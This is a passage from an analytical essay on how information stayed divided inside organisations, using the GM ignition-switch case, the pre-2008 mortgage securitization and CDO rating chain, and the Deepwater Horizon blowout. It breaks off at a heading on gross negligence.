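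Some employees avoided responsibility without hiding any particular fact. Valukas described the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others, and the "GM nod", in which everyone agreed to a plan that no one intended to carry out. One employee told Valukas he was reluctant to press safety concerns because he believed the company had pushed out his predecessor for doing so. Such behaviour can keep information divided even when people have the opportunity to share it.

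Valukas was not fully independent. His firm also represented GM in the settlement with prosecutors, and the Center for Auto Safety (2014) called his report a corporate defence against criminal charges. He also had no access to witnesses at Delphi. However, prosecutors praised GM's internal investigation for steadily giving them unvarnished facts, and GM's later admissions were more damaging than his testimony.

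Those admissions rule out divided knowledge as the main explanation for the last 20 months. By May 2012, GM's safety director, its safety lawyer and the managers investigating the fault were attending the same meetings about it. Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, testified that she learned of the switch problem only on 31 January. If that is true, she learned of it so late because people who understood the danger had kept the case outside the normal recall process. Prosecutors concluded that those people had delayed the recall until GM could fully explain and handle the problem.

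## Mortgage risk along the securitization chain before 2008

In the American mortgage market before 2008, the evidence about risky home loans was spread across separate companies linked mainly by contracts, rather than across offices of one company as at General Motors. Lenders sold their loans to banks, which pooled thousands of them and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments, a practice called securitization. When house prices fell after 2006 and many borrowers stopped paying, the losses nearly brought down the world's banks.

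In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2011) studied how people in these markets decided what the securities were worth. A third of his 87 interviews took place before the crisis began. He cites an October 2008 International Monetary Fund estimate that put total losses at $1.4 trillion. The largest category, $290 billion, came from a product little known outside finance, collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) built mostly out of pieces of mortgage securities.

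### One loan's journey

Suppose a self-employed roofer borrows $200,000 in 2006 to buy a house. His credit score is 621, and he states his income without proof. A bank puts his loan into a mortgage security. A CDO then buys part of that security, along with parts of many others, and issues its own securities.

| Who | What they could know | What they passed on | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
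| Broker | That the roofer had little work last winter | His application | Whatever the form did not ask for |
| Lender | His application and credit report, and anything its staff found out by asking | His credit score, the loan's terms and the value of the house | How steady his income looked |
| Securitizing bank | The lender's data, and a reviewer's grades for some of the loans | Data on the loans | The reviewer's grades |
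| Due-diligence firm | The roofer's file, if the bank chose it for review | A grade and comments, to the bank and the seller | Its doubts, as far as investors were concerned |
| Rating agency's mortgage group | The bank's data on the loans | A rating for each part of the mortgage security | The individual loans |
| Rating agency's CDO group | Those ratings | A rating for each part of the CDO | How alike the underlying loans were |
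| CDO manager | The ratings, and the loan data if there was time to study them | Parts of the CDO, with their ratings | Most of the loan data |
| Investor | Often little more than the CDO's rating and the interest it paid | The same, if the investor bought insurance | Nothing more, because so little was left |
| Insurer | The CDO's rating and its own CDO staff's analysis | Nothing, as the last in the chain | What its mortgage staff knew, unless the two groups talked |

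The last investor can know nothing about the roofer even if nobody in this chain lies. The summaries also served a purpose, since ratings helped address a concern about complexity. Lewis Ranieri, a pioneer of the market, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, that policy makers had asked how buyers could understand anything so complicated.

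### What lenders found out about borrowers

A lender can easily put the roofer's credit score on a form, but judging whether his trade is steady takes staff time, and that judgement is hard to write into a contract. Economists call facts like the score "hard" information and judgements like this "soft" information. Investors bought loans based on hard information, so a lender that expected to sell a loan had less reason to pay staff to gather soft information.

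The problem also appeared in the 1880s, when American companies sold bonds backed by Western farm mortgages. The companies' local agents generally worked on commission and approved loans too generously. Most of the companies failed in the depression of the 1890s.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening*, looked for the same effect in more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. They used a quirk in how the market treated the FICO score, the standard American credit score. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of American mortgages, warned lenders to be cautious about borrowers who scored below 620. Keys and his colleagues argue that other investors adopted 620 as a rule of thumb, which made a loan to someone with 621 easier to sell than a loan to a practically identical borrower with 619.

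Among loans with little or no proof of income, about twice as many securitized loans had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. Keys and colleagues found that the loans just above 620 defaulted more often within two years, although their borrowers should have been very slightly safer. The increase was 10 to 25 per cent of the average default rate, which was 5 per cent. Loans with full proof of income had a similar jump in numbers at a score of 600, but no significant jump in defaults. This suggests that lenders had cut back on gathering soft information, which matters less when income is fully documented.

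*Securitization and moral hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) offers a different explanation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised lenders directly to examine borrowers with credit scores below 620 more carefully, and had built the cutoff into widely used approval software. Lenders would then have checked a borrower at 620 less thoroughly than one at 619 even if they meant to keep both loans. The earlier data contained only loans that lenders had sold, so they could not show whether the share sold rose at 620.

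Bubb and Kaufman had data on both sold and unsold loans. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, while the share that lenders sold fell by 0.6 points. If lenders had checked borrowers above that score less carefully because their loans were easier to sell, the share sold should have risen.

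Keys and his co-authors had pointed to New Jersey and Georgia, where laws against predatory lending made loans harder to securitize. The jumps at 620 shrank under the laws and came back after repeal. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the laws also restricted risky lending directly and had no measurable effect on the share of loans sold. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, then reported that securitization did affect screening of low-documentation subprime loans (subprime loans go to borrowers with poor credit histories). They attributed this partly to how quickly lenders could sell the loans. Bubb and Kaufman had objected to studying low-documentation loans separately, because asking for less documentation is itself a way of screening less.

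Their criticism makes the jump at 620 a poor measure of securitization's effect, but it does not show that securitization had no effect. Rajan, Seru and Vig took another approach in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, using subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. As securitization grew, lenders relied more on hard information to set interest rates. A default model fitted to the early years predicted too few defaults in later years, especially among borrowers for whom soft information was most useful. Falling house prices may explain part of that error, but the result fits the idea that a score of 621 came to indicate a riskier borrower once lenders had stopped asking further questions.

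### Loan reviews that stayed with the banks

Before buying a pool of mortgages, a bank often hired a due-diligence firm to check some of the loan files. The former president of Clayton Holdings told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that the company was the largest such firm in the United States and Europe. In *Testimony of Vicki Beal*, Vicki Beal (2010) spoke for the company and explained how the reviews worked.

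The bank usually picked 10 to 20 per cent of the loans in a pool for Clayton to review. Clayton gave a loan grade 1 if it met the lender's own guidelines, grade 2 if it fell short but had strengths that made up for this, and grade 3 if it fell short and had no such strengths. The seller could improve a grade by supplying missing papers. The bank could waive a grade 3 and buy the loan anyway, which Clayton recorded as "2W". Clayton did not check whether the documents were genuine, and it generally never learned which loans the bank bought.

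A bank can also use a random sample to estimate how many of the unreviewed loans are faulty. Suppose it has Clayton check 150 loans out of 1,000, chosen at random, and 30 of them get a final grade of 3. The bank should expect about 170 of the other 850 to break the lender's guidelines too, and it would still buy those loans if it rejected only the 30.

Clayton could not safely make this calculation, because banks generally did not tell it whether they had chosen the sample at random or picked out the loans that worried them. Investors could not make it either. Beal knew of no case of a bank giving Clayton's reports to investors or rating agencies, and as far as the company knew, the securities' offering documents did not mention its work. The reports belonged to the banks, which used them to negotiate lower prices from the lenders.

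This differs from the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. The contract limited what Clayton could pass on, but the bank had the grades and sold the loans without disclosing them. A bank that understood what the grades implied was withholding information, even if banks normally kept such reports private.

A loan could miss the guidelines because its appraisal did not support the price of the house, or only because the borrower's credit score was 640 where the lender required 650. A count of failed grades may therefore include some sound loans, but it also misses any loan whose file contained convincing forgeries. HuffPost reported that Clayton gave the commission its data on loans from 2006 and early 2007, and the commission published some of the results. Clayton complained that analysts had misinterpreted them, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency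 MBS Due Diligence* (2010).

### False statements about the loans

Some of the information that did reach investors was wrong. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that the contracts for mortgage sales misstated the borrower's equity, the value of the house minus the debt on it, in 7 to 14 per cent of loans. If the roofer had taken out a second loan on his house, for example, he would have less equity than an investor who knew only of the first loan would think. Misreported loans defaulted 70 per cent more often than similar loans, so if 20 per cent of the similar loans defaulted, 34 per cent of the misreported ones would.

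Piskorski and his co-authors concluded that the errors probably entered late in the chain, after the borrower had dealt with the lender. They found errors in securities sold by every reputable intermediary. Pools with misreported loans did not sell at a discount, which is good evidence that buyers did not know which pools contained them, or at least did not demand compensation.

A later study counted more kinds of misreporting and found it in 48 per cent of the loans examined. It covered hidden second loans, inflated appraisals and investors who claimed they would live in the house. Strauss (2016), in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans*, summarizes its conclusion that homebuyers, appraisers, lenders and underwriters all contributed. Much of this was individual secrecy, but it succeeded partly because most later buyers in the chain relied on the reported figures and could not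 check them against the borrower's papers.

### How many slices can fail together

Even someone with accurate loan data would have needed further calculations to see the danger in a CDO. The constructor of a mortgage security divides it into slices called tranches, and the lowest tranche absorbs the first losses. Rating agencies grade the tranches from AAA, the safest, downwards.

Suppose a pool holds $1 billion of mortgages, and investors have $40 million in a slice that absorbs losses between 4 and 8 per cent of the pool. The slice loses nothing until the pool's losses pass 4 per cent. It then loses a quarter of its value for each further percentage point, so it has lost half its value when the pool's losses reach 6 per cent and all of it at 8 per cent.

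Now a bank buys the same slice from 100 such pools and builds a $4 billion CDO. It also divides the CDO into slices and protects the top one against the first 30 per cent of the CDO's losses. The results below show what happens if all the pools worsen together.

| Loss on every mortgage pool | Each 4–8 per cent slice loses | The CDO's assets lose | The CDO's top slice loses | Mortgage slices above 8 per cent lose |
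|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 per cent | Half | Half | 29 per cent | Nothing |
| 8 per cent | Everything | Everything | Everything | Nothing |

If losses rise from 3 to 8 per cent in all 100 mortgage pools, the CDO's top slice goes from losing nothing to losing everything. The top slices of the original mortgage securities, which may carry the same AAA rating, still lose nothing. If only 20 of the pools reach 8 per cent and the others stay at 3, the CDO loses 20 per cent and its top slice loses nothing.

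The rating therefore depends on how likely the pools are to worsen together. Suppose each slice has a 1 in 100 chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing. If the slices fail independently, it is practically impossible for more than 30 to fail. If they all fail or survive together, the top slice has a 1 in 100 chance of a loss, the same as each slice it was built from.

Analysts describe the cases in between with a correlation, a number from 0 to 1. In the simplest version of their model, each slice's performance depends partly on something specific to that slice and partly on something all the slices share, such as national house prices. The correlation is the proportion of the variation in performance that comes from the shared part. For a CDO with a very large number of slices, the chance of a loss on the top slice rises from about 1 in 3,500 at a correlation of 0.3 to about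 1 in 100 at 0.8.

### Two groups of raters

In MacKenzie's account, the agencies' CDO groups used a correlation close to 0.3 partly because of how the agencies divided their work.

The mortgage groups at the big rating agencies rated mortgage securities by asking whether each slice would survive a severe slump. Standard & Poor's, for instance, based its test for an AAA rating on default rates from the Great Depression. The test already assumed a slump that hit every loan at once, so these groups hardly used explicit correlations. The agencies' groups for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) had learned their methods on company debt, where correlation was central. When CDOs made of mortgage securities appeared, all three main agencies gave them to the CDO groups, which accepted the mortgage groups' ratings and treated each slice much like a company bond.

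In 2001, S&P chose a correlation of 0.3 for securities based on the same type of loan. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said this was partly for consistency with the figure for companies in the same industry, which S&P had chosen partly to reproduce the results of an older rule. Moody's arrived at a similar number. Another interviewee said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from the lower slices of mortgage securities unprofitable.

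The choice looked cautious at first. Subprime mortgages made up only 30 to 40 per cent of the assets in these early CDOs, which also held assets such as credit-card debts and aircraft leases. By 2004 their share was commonly three-quarters or more.

The division of work also led the agencies to count the benefit of diversification twice. The mortgage group gave each pool credit for containing loans from all over the country, which limited the harm from a slump in any one city. The CDO group then gave the CDO credit for containing many pools. But most pools contained much the same national mix of loans, so combining them did little to reduce the risk from a nationwide fall in house prices. The two groups could produce this error together even if each followed its usual methods correctly.

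In about 2006 a few CDO specialists at one rating agency, out of curiosity, modelled the underlying mortgages to work out how often the lower slices would fail together, and found a correlation of about 0.8. They considered their method simplistic, and rating these CDOs was not their responsibility at the time, so they never wrote the result up. This is a particularly clear case of structural secrecy, because the specialists had found strong evidence that a crucial assumption was wrong, but the agency's division of work gave them no reason to tell anyone.

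A similar product supports MacKenzie's explanation. Some CDOs were made up of slices of other CDOs, which were backed by company debt. The same group rated both layers, and it did examine the underlying companies. This stricter analysis made the products less profitable, and their market stayed much smaller.

BBB mortgage securities defaulted far more often than S&P had assumed. In its June 2006 CDO model, S&P gave a BBB mortgage slice, near the bottom of the grades that cautious investors accept, about a 0.5 per cent chance of defaulting within three years. By July 2009, 56 per cent of the BBB slices of subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted, compared with 0.1 per cent of the AAA slices. CDOs had repackaged BBB slices like these into securities that were mostly rated AAA.

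MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies saw this danger and ignored it to earn fees. This finding is less certain for the mortgage groups, because the agency staff he interviewed were mainly CDO specialists. Internal e-mails that a Senate subcommittee released in 2010 suggest that staff felt pressure to keep market share and that some doubted the ratings.

### The buyers who used to check

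Before CDOs became large buyers, investors in the BBB slices provided another safeguard. They stood to lose money early, so many of them studied the loans themselves. Some asked for the electronic records of every mortgage, took up to a week to go through them and refused to buy until the bank had changed the pool. Banks needed to sell the BBB slices, so they took these investors' complaints seriously. Buyers of AAA slices almost never asked for the mortgage records.

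By 2005 and 2006 CDOs were buying about 90 per cent of new BBB slices. Their managers often had less than a day to examine a pool, and one firm had set up its tools to do much of the work in an hour or two. Some managers avoided lenders they distrusted, but they had to fill their CDOs to earn their fees. One interviewee said, "They got to buy something." The information that would have led the old buyers to reject a pool still existed, but few of the new buyers had the time or motive to act on it. MacKenzie thinks the shift to CDO buyers very likely made reckless lending easier. But he calls its contribution to the mortgage crisis only a plausible hypothesis, because defaults also had other causes, such as falling house prices, and CDOs were only one of several sources of demand for the higher slices.

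Doubts about the loans also did not easily reach the people who needed to know about them. Traders who expected mortgages to fail could buy credit default swaps, contracts that pay out like insurance if a security defaults. CDOs sold many of these swaps and used the premiums to pay their own investors, so bankers could build another CDO from a sceptic's bet. No public price reflected the sceptics' views until January 2006, when dealers launched the ABX, an index of subprime securities. The index fell sharply in early 2007.

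### Where the losses landed

The banks that built CDOs kept many of the top slices, which were hard to sell because they paid only about a quarter of a percentage point above the benchmark interest rate. Some of the credit risk therefore stayed with these banks, although in April 2006 the IMF had noted a growing recognition that spreading such risk among many investors made the financial system more resilient. Citigroup wrote down $34.1 billion on CDO slices of this kind. The insurer AIG, which had sold protection on them, wrote down $33.2 billion, about half of its total losses.

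A trade at Morgan Stanley shows how divided knowledge could be within a single bank. In 2006 a group of its traders correctly bet $2 billion that BBB mortgage slices would fail. To cover the premiums, they sold protection on at least $16 billion of the top slices of CDOs made up largely of the same kind of BBB slices they expected to fail. The bank lost $9 billion on the trade. MacKenzie argues that a trader in the bank's company-debt section would have seen at once that the trade depended on correlation, and that the section would never have allowed such a large position.

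Goldman Sachs exited or hedged most of its mortgage positions several months before the crisis. Several interviewees described it as less rigidly divided than other banks. Around the same time, it had also begun modeling these CDOs using data on the underlying loans. Either difference might explain why it acted early, but MacKenzie could not establish whether the model influenced the decision, and he lacked enough access to banks to compare how they were organized.

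### Missing facts or mistaken beliefs?

In *The Subprime Panic* (2009), the economist Gary Gorton argued that the loss of information was central to the crisis, because the chain was so complex that investors at the far end could not tell how much mortgage risk they held. When the ABX index showed that subprime securities were losing value, nobody could see where the losses were, and lenders became afraid to deal with any bank that might have them. This explains why losses on one type of loan caused a general panic, but it explains less about why investors had paid so much for the securities.

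Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen argued instead, in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), that investors had plenty of information about the loans but were too optimistic about house prices. On this view, investors would still have bought the securities if they had read every loan file. As evidence, they cited a 2005 analysis in which the bank Lehman Brothers forecast heavy losses on subprime securities if house prices fell but considered a fall unlikely.

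Much of the other evidence supports them. Investors knew that many borrowers had not proved their incomes, and according to a 2006 conference report that MacKenzie quotes, they paid extra for such loans because these borrowers were slower to refinance. Mortgage investors had traditionally worried about early repayment because the government had protected them against default for decades. Mark Adelson, an analyst at the bank Nomura, found that specialists were widely aware of mortgage fraud before the crisis. The banks closest to the loans kept many of the CDO slices that later collapsed, which they would probably not have done if they had understood the danger and were simply exploiting their customers' ignorance.

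But investors had no access to Clayton's grades and could not easily detect the false figures in the sale contracts. Morgan Stanley's traders were pessimistic about mortgages and still treated an AAA rating as safe, so optimism about house prices does not fully explain the bank's loss. The traders may have expected a milder slump than the one that came, one that many BBB slices would have survived. Even so, the safety of their CDOs depended on the same slices they were betting against.

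Beliefs about house prices best explain why people overpaid for mortgage securities in general, since investors could not have learned from pooling every loan file that prices would fall nationwide. The division between mortgage and CDO specialists helps explain why CDOs were so much more fragile than other securities with the same rating. The specialists who calculated a correlation of 0.8 could do so by analysing the two layers together, without predicting the housing market.

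### Reasons not to look

Many people in the chain also had little to gain from asking. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and about three-quarters of American fund managers in one survey had to observe a minimum rating. A rating agency employee recalled telling investors that another agency's AAA product deserved only BBB. The investors agreed but still welcomed the higher rating because it reduced the capital they had to set aside. The product was an unusual CDO based on company debt, so the story does not show what buyers of mortgage CDOs privately believed.

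Issuers of the securities paid the rating agencies, and an issuer could go to a competitor if it disliked a rating. An agency that paid for a slower and stricter analysis therefore risked losing business. Some people may have practised deliberate ignorance, avoiding a fact because knowing it would have been to their disadvantage. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the leaders of finance had "ignored warnings" and that the crisis was avoidable.

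Pay and accounting rules encouraged traders to accept the ratings even when the profit was tiny. Traders at the Swiss bank UBS bought $15 billion of top CDO slices and insured them, which left a profit of roughly $7.5 million a year. Because the position counted as fully hedged, the bank could record expected future profits immediately. But the insurers might be unable to pay in a disaster large enough to hit the top slices. A risk manager at another bank told MacKenzie that people "bought protection they knew was worthless" but were sure they would never need it. Such traders had a financial reason not to examine the CDOs closely, but they also seem to have believed that the slices were safe.

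## Divided responsibility in the Deepwater Horizon blowout

On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas rushed up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 of the 126 people on it. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. As in the mortgage market, contracts linked the companies involved, but here many of the people who needed each other's information worked on the same rig or in the same Houston office building.

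The most detailed account is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), by the lawyers who investigated the blowout for the National Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama had set up. The lawyers could not compel anyone to testify, and the two BP supervisors who oversaw the decisive test declined to speak to them. The best evidence of the supervisors' reasoning is therefore the notes that BP's own investigators took soon after the accident.

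### The well and the companies

The Macondo well lay under about 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) of water and reached 18,360 feet (5,600 metres) below sea level. While a crew drills, it keeps the well full of a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. When drilling ends, the crew lines the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pumps cement to the bottom to seal the well off from the oil and gas. The blowout preventer, a 300-ton stack of valves for closing the well, sat on the seabed. A wide pipe called the riser connected it to the rig.

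By 20 April the crew had pumped the cement and was preparing to leave, so that a cheaper rig could later bring the well into production. BP planned to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet below sea level before adding a second cement plug. The mud weighed about 14 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs 8.6, so the change would reduce the pressure at the bottom of the well by roughly 2,400 pounds per square inch (psi). Until the crew set the plug, the cement at the bottom would be the only barrier inside the well. The blowout preventer could stop an explosion only if someone noticed oil or gas coming up and closed it in time.

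BP, the operator, leased the site, designed the well and directed the work, but employed only seven of the people aboard the rig. Transocean owned the rig and employed 79 people on it, including the crew that drilled the well and watched it for leaks. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement, and its subsidiary Sperry Drilling supplied specialists to monitor data from the well. The Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator, approved BP's plans. The agency had no rule requiring the pressure test that later revealed the leak, and its staff lacked the training to judge the project's overall risk.

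### Halliburton's cement tests

On 9 April the rock at the bottom of the well cracked and let mud escape. To avoid cracking it again, BP and Halliburton used a light cement full of nitrogen bubbles. If the bubbles merge or escape before the cement sets, oil and gas may be able to pass through it. A laboratory can check for this by letting a sample harden and weighing the top and the bottom. For the Macondo cement, both parts should have weighed about 14.5 pounds per gallon.

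| Test, 2010 | Top (pounds per gallon) | Bottom (pounds per gallon) | When BP received the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 | 17.6 | Not before the blowout |
| 17 February | 15.9 | 15.9 | 8 March |
| 13 April | 15.7 | 15.1 | Never |
| 18 April | 15.0 | 15.0 | 26 April, six days after the blowout |

Three of the four tests clearly failed. Halliburton maintained that the last one had passed, but its technicians had first stirred the cement at high temperature for three hours, which outside experts thought made a pass more likely. The February tests are weaker evidence because the recipe used then contained about twice as much of an additive that delays setting as the final recipe did. After the accident, Chevron tested the final recipe for the National Oil Spill Commission and could not produce a stable foam in any of nine attempts.

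BP's engineers decided when to pump the cement, so they needed the test results that Halliburton's laboratory held. On 17 April, Jesse Gagliano, the Halliburton engineer who designed the cement, sent BP two laboratory reports that did not include the failed result from four days earlier. The commission's lawyers called this selective reporting, but could not tell whether the responsible staff at Halliburton had missed the results or had seen them and thought them harmless. It is also unclear whether anyone at Halliburton read the last result before pumping began on the evening of 19 April.

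BP could have learned more about the cement than it did. For six weeks it had held a technical report that included one failed foam stability test, but the report didn't state what counted as passing, and nobody at BP asked about the result. In March a BP cement specialist had warned of "significant stability challenges" with foamed cement in this well, but his colleagues did not ask him to review the recipe. When he saw it after the accident, he immediately raised several concerns. BP's engineers had also asked Halliburton to replace Gagliano because they distrusted his work, but they did not check it more closely in the meantime. Asked why BP had not insisted on seeing the tests before pumping, a company representative said, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests."

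The missing results may not have concerned the fault that let oil into the well. After a trial in 2013, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) concluded that the cement was unstable but that this did not cause the blowout. In the court's view, the cement had flowed to the wrong place through a break near the bottom of the casing. Even so, the failed tests would have given everyone a reason to doubt the seal, and a redesign would have delayed the job.

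### Six centralizers or 21

A centralizer holds the casing in the middle of the hole. If the casing leans to one side, cement flows up the wider gap and leaves channels of mud in the narrower one, through which oil and gas can later flow. A BP plan from January 2010 called for at least 11 centralizers. At the end of March, a BP engineer asked the supplier, Weatherford, for seven to ten, heard that it had six in stock, and took those.

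Gagliano worked on the same floor as BP's Macondo engineers in Houston. On 15 April he warned them that his computer model predicted channels if they used only six centralizers, and he later showed that 21 would reduce the problem. BP's engineering team leader, Gregg Walz, had 15 more flown to the rig the next morning, but they turned out to need separate collars to hold them in place. John Guide, the BP manager responsible for the rig's operations, cancelled the plan because such collars had slipped on other jobs and could jam the casing on its way down. He also noted that fitting the extra centralizers would take ten hours, which would have cost BP roughly $400,000 at the rig's rate of about $1 million a day.

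BP did not tell Halliburton about the decision. Gagliano heard about it from a colleague on the rig and asked BP to confirm it, but nobody replied. He ran the model again, and on the evening of 18 April he sent BP a report that predicted a "SEVERE" risk of gas flow. The crew had started lowering the casing that morning. Gagliano and Walz discussed the channels the next day, and Walz raised them with Guide, but BP went ahead.

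This warning reached the people who could act on it, but they rejected it. They had some reason to doubt the model, because Gagliano had assumed seven evenly spaced centralizers and the wrong pressure in the rock. But four days earlier they had relied on the same model, with less complete data, to justify the well's design.

The people on the rig who would soon have to judge the cement knew less. Transocean never learned that Halliburton had recommended more than six centralizers. The technician Weatherford had sent to install the extra ones was worried enough about the change of plan to call his supervisor, who told him, "Third party, we do what the company man requests."

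Neither BP nor Halliburton treated the number of centralizers as a safety issue. Both expected that, at worst, the cement would need repair, and Gagliano later told congressional investigators that he had not foreseen a problem controlling the well. The commission's lawyers could not establish whether the missing centralizers contributed to the blowout, so the dispute is better evidence of how BP handled a contractor's advice than of why the cement failed.

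### The negative pressure test

On the afternoon of 20 April, the crew tested whether the cement would hold once the mud was gone. They filled the drill pipe, a narrow pipe running down into the well, with seawater. They closed a rubber seal in the blowout preventer around the pipe, so that the mud in the riser no longer weighed on the well. They were then to open the top of the drill pipe, let the pressure fall to zero and close it again. The pressure would stay at zero if the cement was sound, but rise if oil or gas was leaking in.

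| Attempt | Pressure in the drill pipe after release | Pressure in the drill pipe after closing |
|---|---|---|
| First, just before 5 p.m. | 260 psi | 1,262 psi |
| Second, about 5:25 p.m. | 0 | 773 psi |
| Third, just before 6 p.m. | Almost 0 | 1,400 psi |

After the first attempt, the crew found fluid leaking down past the rubber seal, which could have explained the reading. After they tightened the seal, only a leak from the rock could explain the rising pressure. An expert cited by the commission's lawyers called the third result a "conclusive failure". The pressure in that test was roughly what the oil and gas would have produced with no cement in the well.

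Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean drilling supervisor, had another explanation, according to three BP employees. He said the heavy mud in the riser was pressing on the rubber seal, which passed the pressure into the well below. He called this the "bladder effect" and said it happened all the time. None of the industry experts the lawyers consulted believed the effect existed. Even if it did, opening the pipe would have released the pressure, and it would not have come back. Transocean disputes the BP employees' account, and Anderson died in the explosion. But a few days later, one of BP's supervisors was still defending the theory in an e-mail to his managers.

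BP had two senior representatives aboard, the well site leaders Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine. Vidrine remained uneasy and asked for another test, this time on the kill line, a separate pipe between the blowout preventer and the rig. The crew released the pressure and watched for 30 minutes, and nothing flowed, but the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. Both pipes opened into the same well and should have shown the same pressure, so something was wrong with at least one of the readings. According to the federal court's findings, which Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II* reproduces in part, BP's well site leaders declared the test a success at about 7:55 p.m., and Transocean's crew agreed.

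Something had probably blocked the kill line. To keep the mud and seawater apart, BP had pumped in 454 barrels of a thick material left over from sealing cracks in the rock. Some of it had leaked below the rubber seal, and its supplier had warned BP that it could set in narrow passages. A closed valve or frozen gas could also have blocked the line. The investigators found no sign that anyone had used or tested the material to separate mud from seawater before. BP chose it because it could legally be dumped at sea after passing through the well, but would have had to go ashore as hazardous waste if left unused.

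Unlike the cement results, the evidence of the leak was visible to everyone who had to judge it, but they had no good way to interpret it. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test or trained people to read it, and BP's instructions for the day gave no criteria for passing or failing. Nobody had calculated what pressures or volumes to expect. Kaluza was temporarily replacing a man who had worked on the rig since 2001. The group also already believed that the cement was good, and may have kept testing until they got a result that fitted this belief. If they had known about the failed laboratory tests and the predicted channels, they would have had more reason to suspect a leak.

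### Why nobody asked the engineers ashore

BP's engineers in Houston often answered questions from the rig and could have explained the two readings. BP did not require its well site leaders to consult them before moving on, and once the group had accepted the bladder effect as the explanation, it had no questions left to ask. Guide later said he would have expected a call about pressures like these.

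Shortly before 9 p.m., about an hour after the test, the BP engineer Mark Hafle called Vidrine on the rig from Houston to ask how the work was going. Vidrine told him that there had been problems with the test but that the crew had resolved them. He may have mentioned the 1,400 psi reading, and Hafle could see the recorded pressures on his own screen. The investigators found no evidence that the two men discussed the reading further. If Hafle did hear the figure, he had enough information to stop the work nearly an hour before the explosion.

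The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, uses the conflicting pressures and a conversation between a well site leader and an engineer ashore as case studies in "non-technical skills", such as communication and decision-making. BP also had a room in Houston that received live data from the rig, but it used the room mainly for meetings, and nobody there watched the data for signs of a leak.

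### Transocean's near-accident in the North Sea

Four months earlier, on 23 December 2009, another Transocean rig had come close to a blowout in the North Sea. Its crew had also just passed a negative pressure test and was replacing mud with seawater in a way that made the returning fluid hard to measure. A barrier that had passed its test then failed, and oil and gas rose to the drill floor and spilled into the sea. Investigators concluded that the successful test had left the crew "blinkered".

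Transocean knew all this but did not tell the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. It owned both rigs, so no contract prevented it from sharing the information. The incident may have seemed less relevant because it happened while the other rig's crew was preparing a well for production, and because the barrier that failed was a valve and not cement. BP also gave a warning that was too narrow. In March, oil or gas had entered the Macondo well for about 30 minutes before the crew noticed. BP circulated the lessons and told its supervisors to watch the well more closely, but it focused on the drilling phase, which was over by 20 April.

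The North Sea lesson was that a barrier can fail after passing a test. It could hardly have helped the crew interpret the test at Macondo, because the barrier there had never passed, but it might have helped in the last hour before the explosion. Data from the rig showed signs of a leak from 9:01 p.m. At about 9:30 the crew stopped the pumps because a pressure reading looked odd, then discussed it for about ten minutes without telling Vidrine or the Sperry specialist whose job was to monitor the well. The first explosion came at about 9:49. A crew that had just read about another well flowing after a successful test might have closed the blowout preventer before discussing the reading.

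### How each company relied on the others

BP hired contractors for their specialist knowledge, but each was responsible for its own task, and BP for combining the results. A contractor also had little to gain by criticizing a customer's decisions. Gagliano said he would have recommended a sonic check of the finished cement, but that BP never asked him. After the job, a Halliburton employee reported that he was completely satisfied with the cementing. He later explained that the job had been successful "on the surface" and that he could not be sure the cement had sealed the well.

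BP's engineers accepted a risky cement job partly because they thought they could repair it, which assumed someone would notice if it failed. They left the details of the pressure test to the rig because they thought Transocean's crew knew how to run one. On the rig, BP's well site leaders accepted the bladder effect as an explanation because Transocean's men were so experienced, while Transocean has since argued that its crew relied on BP to interpret the result. NASA had also depended on contractors, but its reviewers at least made the contractors defend their analysis in person.

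Two safeguards protect much less when the people running one trust the other. Suppose cement jobs fail one time in ten, and a pressure test misses one failure in ten. If the two errors are independent, a bad seal will go undetected in only one well in 100. Now suppose confidence in the cement leads the testers to explain away half of the bad readings. A bad seal will then go undetected in about one well in 20, although the companies can still point to two separate checks.

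The blowout preventer was the last safeguard, and the crew used it too late. Oil and gas were already above it in the riser, so the commission's lawyers concluded that even a perfect device could not have prevented the explosions, though it might have limited the spill. The court found that poor maintenance had disabled an automatic function that would have sealed the well. WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says* describes a draft Chemical Safety Board report with a different explanation, that the drill pipe had buckled inside the device.

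### The finding of gross negligence

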